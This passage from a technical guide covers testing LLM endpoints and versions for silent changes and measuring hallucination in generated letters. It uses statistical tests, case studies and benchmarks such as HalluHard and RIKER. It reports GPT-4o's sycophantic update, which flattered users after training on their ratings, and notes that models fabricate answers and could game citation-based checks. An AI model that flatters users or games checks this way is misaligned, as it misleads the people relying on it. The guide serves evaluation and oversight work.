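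### When an endpoint returns only text

A newer method gets much of the same sensitivity from text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. They call these border inputs. If the scores of the two tokens differ by g, the leading token's probability relative to the other is:

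P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

Changing g from 0 to 0.01 raises this probability from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At a low temperature, a tiny update to the model can therefore turn an even split between two words into the same word almost every time.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester samples each of these 50 times as a baseline, then regularly samples five of them three times each. One prompt is not enough because, when two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time. The researchers average the results over prompts and, in live monitoring, count only changes that last at least four days.

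On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, this method scored 0.9 for detection and cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at about the same cost. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different one.

Border inputs are not always available. The researchers found at least one on 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Those endpoints were all fairly cheap, so the share could differ for the most expensive models. The method also works best at or near temperature zero, which some models do not let customers set.

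Another option is to ask questions with a few possible answers, such as a request to pick a color, and count the answers. Different models tend to favor different answers when asked to choose at random. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with a stored reference. In tests on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method nearly always detected that one model had replaced another. For the four models they priced, each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, not counting the one-time cost of the reference. Such an audit might have shown whether the reseller in Liu's experiment was still serving GPT-4o. The tests did not include small updates to the same model, so it is unclear how well the method would detect those.

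Lower numerical precision can be hard to detect from text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares three methods, none of which reliably detected 8-bit versions of two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Detection also depends on the prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one prompt with many plausible answers exposed a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model in 42% of queries. A prompt with more predictable answers did so in only 6%, about the same as the false-alarm rate. A tester should therefore check that the same prompts can detect a known change before trusting a negative result.

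### Setting alarms for repeated tests

An hourly test makes 8,760 comparisons a year. At a 5% threshold, it will raise about 438 false alarms even if the endpoint never changes. If neighboring tests share responses, the alarms will cluster, but the expected total stays the same.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Requiring a p-value below 1/8,760, or about 0.00011, reduces the expected number of false alarms to one a year. The test must be able to produce p-values that small. With four responses on each date, as in the example about Anna, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, so no change could trigger the alarm. Ten responses on each date allow values as low as 0.00001, but the tester needs tens of thousands of shuffles to estimate them well.

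Confirming each alarm with new data reduces sensitivity less. If both the first test and the confirmation use a 1% threshold, the expected number of false alarms is 8,760 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.9 a year. This assumes the two tests are independent. If both use the same January baseline and that baseline is unusual, both may produce the same wrong result. To reduce this risk, the tester can hold back a second batch of January responses for confirmations.

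Neither approach makes good use of weak evidence that accumulates over many hours. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, provide a general method for combining it. It relies on e-values, which are measures of evidence that average no more than 1 when nothing has changed. One standard way to convert a p-value is e = 1 / (2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.71. After each test, the tester updates a running score:

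new score = max(old score, 1) × e

Because the score never falls below 1, it can grow quickly after a change even if a long quiet period came first. If the tester sets the alarm at 8,760, the average wait for a false alarm will be at least 8,760 tests, or a year of hourly testing. A change that produces a p-value of 0.01 every hour will set off the alarm after six hours, and one that produces 0.05 every hour will take twelve. A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change.

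The guarantee holds only if each e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results were. Reusing one small baseline can break this condition, because an unrepresentative baseline affects every later comparison. A larger baseline reduces the problem. The tester can also extend the null test to continuous monitoring by running the whole alarm procedure on a model known not to have changed.

A monitor that keeps its old baseline after a real change will raise the same alarm indefinitely. The system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the latest sample the new baseline after each alarm. It collects 800 very short responses at a time, converts them into vectors and combines the evidence from successive tests using e-values. In controlled trials, it raised one alarm for each change. It detected a new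 model, new serving software or lower precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Tracing an alarm to its cause

An alarm does not reveal what changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The model's weights may have been the same. Changes to hidden instructions can also trigger an alarm. When Miao and colleagues made large changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, such as adding a persona, without changing the model, their test rejected the endpoint every time.

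A detectable change may also be too small to matter to a manager. One of the 37 suspected changes altered the tokens that an endpoint returned but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on coding problems differed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that ignores changes below a set tolerance. The tester first has to choose a behavior to measure, such as toxicity, and decide how much change is acceptable.

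The product can also change while the endpoint stays the same. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic added a 100-word limit on answers to its coding product's hidden instructions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. For the letter tool, the tester should also submit a fixed set of notes through the finished product and use a two-sample test on text to compare the letters. If the letters change but the endpoint does not, the most likely causes are the product's instructions, retrieval or settings. If both change on the same day, the cause is more likely to be the model or its servers.

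Some changes affect only a fraction of requests. The routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, so 20 independent requests would have had a 15% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Anthropic's routing also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Testers are more likely to detect such a change if they spread requests over several accounts, new sessions and different times of day.

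## Measuring what a new version does differently

A statistical test can show that a tool's letters have changed, but not whether they have become less accurate, shorter or warmer. To find out, the tester runs the old and new versions on the same frozen notes, scores several properties of each letter separately, and reads the letters whose scores changed. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the tester can use letters saved from it instead. The tester should rescore both sets with the same scorer, in case the scoring has also changed.

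### Scoring each property separately

For the letter tool, the main properties are factual support, obedience to the manager's instructions, length, tone, format and refusals. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 sets of notes once through each version, gets no refusals, and marks each letter pass or fail on four properties:

| Property | Newly wrong | Newly right | Net change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
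| No unsupported claims | 40 | 35 | −0.5 points | 7.5% |
| Within the length limit | 12 | 90 | +7.8 points | 10.2% |
| Correct format | 60 | 5 | −5.5 points | 6.5% |
| Follows instructions | 9 | 1 | −0.8 points | 1.0% |

A letter is newly wrong if it passed under the old version and fails under the new one. The average of the four pass rates rises by 0.25 points, so a single overall score would improve slightly even though many more letters now have the wrong format.

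One property can also affect another. Longer letters, for example, usually contain more claims. If 4% of claims are false under both versions, but letters grow from 10 claims to 15, the expected number of false claims per letter rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The tester should therefore report errors both per claim and per letter.

A behavior can also weaken on one measure while growing stronger on another, so tracking only one can mislead. In Facchini's startup experiment, DeepSeek's V3.1 model gave elite-university founders about €30,400 more than other founders when it funded them. With its successor a year later, that gap was €9,400, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. If unfunded founders are counted as receiving zero, the total advantage more than doubled, from about €31,000 to €75,000.

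### Flip rate and McNemar's test

The flip rate counts both gains and losses. In the first row of the table, 75 of the 1,000 letters flip, which is 7.5%. The pass rate falls by only half a point because the gains and losses nearly cancel, even though 40 people's letters now contain an unsupported claim.

McNemar's test shows whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It uses only the flipped cases. If the two versions were equally good overall, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. With b newly wrong and c newly right cases, the statistic is:

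χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 35)² / (40 + 35) = 0.33

This gives a p-value of 0.56, so there is no real evidence of a net change in unsupported claims. For format, 60 losses and 5 gains give a statistic of 46.5 and a p-value far below 0.001. An exact calculation is more reliable when there are only a few flips, as with instructions, where ten flips split nine to one. Ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 2% of the time, so the p-value is 0.02.

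The test assumes that each set of notes contributes one independent outcome. If the tester scores several claims per letter, resampling whole sets of notes, as described earlier, is better.

Some flips are run-to-run noise. You can measure this noise with a null test, which means asking the same model the same questions twice. For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked three models identical questions about moral dilemmas on two occasions, between three days and four weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 1.2% of its answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna changed 14.4%. On questions like these, a flip rate of 7.5% would suggest a real change in either Claude model but would be unremarkable for Luna.

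If the tester runs each version twice, the noise can be subtracted. Let p be the chance that a given set of notes produces a passing letter under the old version, and q the chance under the new one. Then:

flip rate between versions − average flip rate within versions = average of (p − q)²

If the flip rate is 7.5% between versions and averages 5% within them, the difference is 0.025. Its square root is about 0.16, so the chance of a passing letter has typically changed by around 16 percentage points. The change may be concentrated in a few kinds of notes.

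Reading the flipped letters can show which kinds of letters flip. The tester should first rerun those notes several times on both versions, because some letters will flip back, and then read the remaining pairs without knowing which version wrote which. The tester might find, for example, that most of the newly wrong letters come from notes that mention a team award, which the new version credits to one person. The tester should also read some pairs that did not flip, in case the scoring missed something. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends a flip rate for outcomes such as answering or refusing, but warns that the rate misses changes in what an answer says.

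### A changed default that looked like a lost ability

The best-known comparison of model versions shows how a pass rate can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The paper's first draft reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Noise could not explain such a fall. As Kaplan notes, the paper also reported how often each version gave a different answer when asked again, and the rates were only 2.8% and 7.0%.

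The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. On such a test, a model with no mathematical ability can get a perfect score or a score of zero, depending on its default answer:

| Model's answer | Score on primes | Score on composites (non-primes) | Score on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

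Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test, and the revised accuracy figures were 84% for March and 51% for June. If half the numbers in the new test were composite and the results for primes stayed the same, the March version was right about roughly 70% of the composites and the June version about nearly all of them. The June version thus performed much like a model that always answers "composite". The March version did better than any fixed answer could, so performance did decline, but by much less than the first draft reported.

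The prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The March version did so and wrote 821 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, often just "No". The revised paper attributes part of the decline to this change. GPT-4 might therefore still have identified primes with a different prompt, but customers who relied on the original prompt got worse answers.

The first draft also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran unedited fell from 52% to 10%. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put extra quotation marks around its code, which stopped it from running. A customer's software would have failed on those answers too, but removing the marks is much easier than repairing bad code.

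The letter tool's tests could have the same weakness as the prime-number test. If none of the test notes mention an award, a version that never mentions awards will get a perfect score for not inventing them, even though it would leave out real ones. The tester needs notes with and without awards, and should report the results for each separately.

### Changes under a fixed model name

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labeled as different. A model can also change under a pinned, or fixed, name, as Facchini found with GPT-4.1. According to Huang, Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Anthropic also warns there that changes to routing, safety filters and sampling software can cause "minor differences".

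Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using 768 matched trials. The model had the same name in both months. When the prompts requested a low level of reasoning, its reasoning text shrank from 279 characters to none. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care.

Huang measured two biases on a scale from −1 to 1, with the model's reasoning switched off. The effect of option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of asking whether the model "opposed" rather than "approved of" an action stayed at −0.273. Someone who tracked only the second effect would have missed the change in the first.

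The halving is uncertain because it is based on only 11 groups of matched questions, but larger comparisons showed drops of 41% to 48%. The prompts went through a program that added its own text, which stayed the same except for date and version stamps. Huang could not determine what had changed on Anthropic's side.

Some pinned models do not change noticeably. In the autumn of 2026, Facchini retested five models under the same names after five weeks, and three showed no reliable change. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, which passed the strict statistical test. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference appeared to halve, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had moved almost as much between the first and second halves of a single run. With only one run on each date, a researcher could easily mistake that instability for drift.

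Aliases are riskier. Kaplan describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior reversed within two months.

Output format is especially likely to break when a customer moves between models. *Test Before You Deploy* ran 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Results were stable for tasks involving databases and logins but not for those requiring JSON, a strict format for exchanging data. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra information, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. In the letter tool, a similar fault could put "Here is your letter:" at the top of a letter that the software sends automatically.

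The same study reports a possible silent update, because a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. This is weak evidence, since ordinary variation could easily explain the failure. A task that succeeds 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same, so the tester should rerun the frozen prompts regularly. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes sets of frozen prompts that cost a few dollars or less per model. Parikh also found that the same model could behave differently when the software around it changed, so some of the reruns should go through the finished product.

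### What the providers' own tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update passed the company's checks. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results.

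The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so flattery could raise the score. A letter tool could develop the same problem if its makers relied on managers' ratings, because managers might prefer letters that overstate an employee's achievements, and the employers who later read those letters would not be rating them.

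Several of the changes had also looked beneficial when OpenAI evaluated them separately. OpenAI initially thought that they caused the problem in combination, which is a good reason to test the exact version that users will receive. The release finished on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said it will block a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

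Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of August 2025 were harder to notice because they affected only some requests. Anthropic says users began reporting worse answers early in the month, but the reports were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

An average score can easily miss a fault like this. Even if every answer affected by the routing error had failed, the model's overall pass rate would at first have fallen by only about 0.8 points. The company also serves its models on three hardware platforms, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes, so a test that reaches only one of them may miss a fault on another. Testers should break down results by server or region where they can, and look for clusters of unusually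 bad answers as well as changes in the average.

Quality problems in Anthropic's coding product in spring 2026 had a different cause but were also hard to trace. Three product changes affected different groups of users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic found that the changes had also affected two related products, Claude Cowork and the company's toolkit for building agents.

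The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning after a long pause shows why single-prompt tests are not enough. Anthropic meant to clear the reasoning only once, so that the session would resume faster, but the software cleared it on every later turn. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), this made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". A test that starts a new session for each prompt would never trigger the bug. Some tests of the letter tool should therefore include a first draft, a pause of more than an hour, and then several requests for revisions.

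### Accepting, delaying or reversing an update

The organization using the tool should set its limits before it sees the results, because people are tempted to excuse failures in a version they already want. *Test Before You Deploy* calls these limits production contracts and recommends a separate one for each kind of risk. For a coding assistant, it suggests a pass rate above 95% on database tasks, perfect compliance with the required format, and no security violations.

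Limits like these need to allow for chance. On 100 prompts, a version with a true pass rate of 96% would miss the 95% requirement about 37% of the time. A pass can also mislead, because even if none of 300 letters contains an invented disciplinary record, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

A better rule compares the limit with a confidence interval. Suppose the company will accept a loss of at most 1 percentage point on any property. For the 1,000 letters in the table, with b newly wrong and c newly right out of n, the standard error of the net change is:

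√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For unsupported claims, the standard error is about 0.87 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.2. The company can't yet tell whether the update meets its limit. For format, the interval runs from a loss of 7.0 points to a loss of 4.0, which is clearly unacceptable.

The company can accept an update if the whole interval is within the limit for every property. If an interval crosses the limit, the company should delay the update and collect more data. It would need about 11,500 sets of notes to rule out a 1-point loss if the net loss in unsupported claims stayed at half a point and the flip rate stayed at 7.5%. The company may decide that a looser limit is good enough, but it should then test that limit on new notes.

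If the interval lies entirely beyond the limit, the company should reject the update or fix the problem and test again. Software might be able to correct the format of the letters in the table without changing the model. The company also has to check that the fix has not made something else worse, since a stricter instruction about format could make the letters less accurate.

Some failures should not be open to trade-offs. Abbas and colleagues recommend setting fixed limits on severe harms that cannot defensibly be weighed against benefits, and comparing costs and benefits only among systems that stay within those limits. The limits should also hold for each affected group. For example, a company might set a fixed limit on invented accusations, so that no improvement in style could make up for exceeding it, and check letters about women and men separately.

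Once an update passes, the company can give it to a small share of managers first and keep the old version ready. Before the release, the company should decide which results would make it switch back and who can order the switch. If a serious fault appears, the company can switch back immediately and investigate afterward.

Providers limit how long a customer can delay moving to a new version. Facchini reviewed the policies of six companies in October 2026 and found that no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral both say they give six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but each gave only three months for the model in the study. Anthropic promises 60 days, while Google states no minimum for its stable models. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash under the old name.

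A company should therefore start testing a replacement as soon as one is available, without waiting for a retirement notice. If the provider changes the model without keeping the old version, the company cannot go back, but it can adjust its instructions, switch to another model it has already tested, or turn off the feature until the letters meet its limits again.

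## Checking the claims in generated text against sources

A tester who checks a letter for hallucinations has to decide what to check its claims against. A claim is faithful if the material given to the tool supports it and factual if it is true, and it can be either one without the other.

Suppose Anna's manager notes that she finished the billing project two weeks early, but according to the company's project log, it finished on the due date. If the tool writes "She finished it two weeks early", the sentence is faithful to the notes but false, because the manager made a mistake. If Anna did win the Employee of the Year award mentioned in the May letter, that claim is true but unfaithful, because the award is not in the notes.

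For a letter tool, faithfulness is usually the better main standard, because the tool's job is to express what the manager knows and the notes are short enough to check against. Testers can't assume the output will be faithful, though. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often add unsupported information or contradict their sources, even when given relevant documents. Factuality matters more when a tool writes from the model's own knowledge, as when it summarizes medical guidelines that nobody supplied. It also takes more work to check, because the tester has to find the evidence first.

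### A letter with twelve claims

Checking a long text usually involves five steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, which are single statements that a checker can judge separately. Replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense by itself.
2. Find the evidence for each claim, in the notes or elsewhere.
3. Read the relevant source in full, since a passage can mean something different in context.
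4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or uncheckable.
5. Divide the number of contradicted and unsupported claims by the number of claims checked.

A person or an AI judge can do each step, but if an AI judge gives the verdicts, the tester should correct the final rate for the judge's errors. Contradicted and unsupported claims are worth counting separately, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

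Suppose the tool turns the original notes about Anna (analyst, four years on the team, led the billing move, finished two weeks early, trained two new hires) into this letter:

> Anna Novak worked on my team as an analyst for four years. She led our move to a new billing system, finished it two weeks early and saved the company $50,000. She also trained two new hires, both of whom earned promotions within a year. In 2024 she won our Employee of the Year award. Anna is a warm colleague and will be an asset to any team.

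| | Atomic claim | Verdict against the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna worked on the manager's team | Supported |
| 2 | Anna was an analyst | Supported |
| 3 | Anna was there for four years | Supported |
| 4 | Anna led the move to a new billing system | Supported |
| 5 | The move finished two weeks early | Supported |
| 6 | The move saved the company $50,000 | Unsupported |
| 7 | Anna trained two new hires | Supported |
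| 8 | Both new hires earned promotions within a year | Unsupported |
| 9 | Anna won the Employee of the Year award | Unsupported |
| 10 | Anna won the award in 2024 | Unsupported |
| 11 | Anna is a warm colleague | Uncheckable (opinion) |
| 12 | Anna will be an asset to any team | Uncheckable (prediction) |

Four of the ten checkable claims are unsupported, so the hallucination rate is 40%. But other reasonable ways of counting give very different results for the same letter:

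| Counting rule | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out claims 11 and 12 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Accept claims 11 and 12 as ordinary letter language | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Reject claims 11 and 12 because the manager never expressed them | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Leave out claims 11 and 12, and merge the award with its year | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| Judge whole sentences, and leave out the last one | 3 of 4 | 75% |

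How the text is split into claims affects the rate. Claims 9 and 10 count one invention twice, because if the award is invented, its year must be too. Splitting can also hide errors. If the software that extracts the claims adds four trivial ones, such as "The company has a billing system", the rate falls from 40% to 29%. The tester should therefore choose the extraction software and counting rules before comparing two versions of a tool, and use the same ones on both.

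How to treat opinions depends on the task. "Anna will be an asset to any team" is a stock phrase that most managers would accept, but "I would rehire her tomorrow" attributes a specific opinion to the manager. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between imagination, which is invention that the prompt permits, and hallucination, which is invention that it does not. They gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks and scored each response for both. On the 55 tasks with enough variation to compare, models that scored higher on imagination tended to score lower on hallucination, with a median correlation of −0.63. This is some evidence that a tool can write freely without making up facts, but it is weaker than the correlation suggests because responses earned credit for imagination only if they passed a check for support. The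 researchers adjusted for this overlap but may not have removed all of it.

### Omitted facts and the effect of length

A tool can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. The sentence "Anna was an analyst on my team and contributed to our move to a new billing system" contains three claims. The notes support all three, so its hallucination rate is zero, but the sentence would do little to help Anna.

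To catch this, the tester also needs to measure recall, the share of important facts in the notes that appear in the letter. Someone should list those facts before seeing any letters and leave out anything that doesn't belong in a reference, such as a medical absence. Anna's notes contain six. Precision is the share of checkable claims that the notes support, and a common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

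F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Letter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter with twelve claims | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0.75 |
| The vague sentence | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0.50 |
| The first letter without claims 6, 8, 9 and 10 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 1.00 |

The vague sentence gets no credit for the billing project because "contributed to" leaves out that Anna led it. The F1 score also ranks a letter with a made-up award above a dull but accurate one. Many managers would rank them the other way, so it is better to report precision and recall separately and use F1 only as a summary.

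An OpenAI chart from August 2025, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows this trade-off in a comparison of GPT-4o with a newer model, gpt-5-main. The share of incorrect claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, but the number of correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. That works out to about 1.0 wrong claims per response for GPT-4o and 0.6 for gpt-5-main. The chart doesn't measure whether users missed the extra correct information.

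Declining to answer has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model looks slightly better if only correct answers are counted, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A letter tool could also decline to guess, for example by leaving a blank where the manager can add an award. The tester should count those blanks separately from errors and omissions.

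Other tests reward length instead. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, gives points for useful content, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. It lowers the score of GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged 3,818 characters, from 57.2 to 51.8, and that of GPT-6 Astra, whose answers averaged 3,185 characters, from 68.2 to 64.7. The size of such a penalty is a judgment about how much readers value brevity, so it helps that OpenAI also reports the unadjusted scores.

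### Searching for evidence

Checking a claim about the wider world requires finding a source. FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues in 2023, helped to establish the practice of splitting long texts into atomic facts and reporting the share that a source supports. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which searches Google for evidence. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

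SAFE works well for facts that are easy to find in an encyclopedia, but it checks claims only against snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows for each page. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives a physics example, the claim that a review article discusses how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks affect a rare kind of particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the article only in general terms. A judge that could read the article found the relevant discussion and accepted the claim.

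Snippets can also make a false claim look true. A search for Anna's award might return "Employee of the Year … Anna Novak" from a company newsletter, even though the full page lists her only as a nominee.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test models on long answers that are difficult to check. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of a model's first two answers, another language model generates a follow-up question, so every conversation has three answers. The model being tested has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

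An AI judge then extracts the cited claims and searches for each source. It runs up to five rounds of searches, opening web pages and PDFs, and stops once it has enough evidence. It keeps only the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, so it can miss something in a long document. For each claim, the judge checks whether the reference matches a real source and whether that source fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check, including one with only partial support, counts as a hallucination.

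Under this definition, a claim passes if it is faithful to its cited source, even if both are wrong, and a true claim fails if its citation is faulty. The judge once rejected a reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. Only claims with citations are extracted, so a model could improve its score by leaving its most doubtful claims uncited.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The table shows how often each method agreed with the students' joint verdicts, and how often the students agreed with each other.

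| Comparison | Is the reference real? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best at the harder task of deciding whether a source supports a claim, but ten answers are a small sample. Agreement is also easier when most claims get the same verdict. Models without web search failed on 75% to 97% of claims about research, so if the sample was similar, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with the students at least three-quarters of the time. Many of the disagreements were about strictness, such as whether a source has to use the same terms as the claim.

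The published rates for law, research and medicine are based on 100 opening questions in each field and up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. These are the results for the two strongest models that the researchers tested both with and without web search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
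| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four fields from 60% to about 30%. That average combines two measures. In programming, the rate is the share of answers in which the judge finds at least one software package, function or installation command that doesn't exist. In the other three fields, it is the share of claims that are hallucinated. Claude's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's rate in law rose slightly with search.

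Search prevented invented references much better than it prevented false accounts of real ones. On the research questions, it reduced GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims still lacked full support from the cited source. So at least 45% of its claims cited a real work that did not fully support them. Fan and colleagues suggest that models often couldn't open the PDFs they found. A tester who checks only whether references exist would miss most of these errors.

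In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. One likely reason is that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. If a manager asks a letter-writing tool for several revisions, an invented award could survive each one. The tester should therefore check the final draft as well as the first.

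Checking a fixed number of claims from each answer keeps long answers from dominating the results. Fan and colleagues argue that this also reduces the advantage of writing fewer, less informative claims. However, it can't detect omissions, so a model that leaves out half of what a doctor needs to know isn't penalized as long as its remaining claims pass the check.

### Results for newer models

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and newer models do better on several related tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users of earlier models had reported a mistake, and is less likely to repeat the reported mistake. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in everyday use. The selection may also favor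 any new model. If some of the conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, they were included because that model failed on them, so a new model that was no better overall could still look better.

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and deducts points for wrong answers, so models do better to decline when unsure. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best original score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra now leads with 44. That is a large improvement in what models know and in how well they recognize what they don't know, but it doesn't show how faithfully they follow a manager's notes.

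### Documents with known answers

A tester can avoid much of the difficulty of finding evidence by inventing the source documents. Roig (2025) calls this method RIKER in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. A program fills a database with made-up people, companies, dates and amounts, and uses templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and employee evaluations. The same people appear across the documents, as they would in a real company. Because the database holds every answer, software can score the model's replies without an AI judge. If a test might have leaked into a model's training data, the tester can generate a new set of documents.

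Some of the questions have no answer in the documents. They might concern a person who doesn't exist, or the pet deposit in a lease that never mentions pets. Any specific answer must then be a fabrication. Roig tested 33 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and these three show how much fabrication can vary among them:

| Model | Correct answers from one document | Fabricated answers, smaller collection | Fabricated answers, larger collection |
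|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 93.6% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4% | 40.9% | 9.6% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 49.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |

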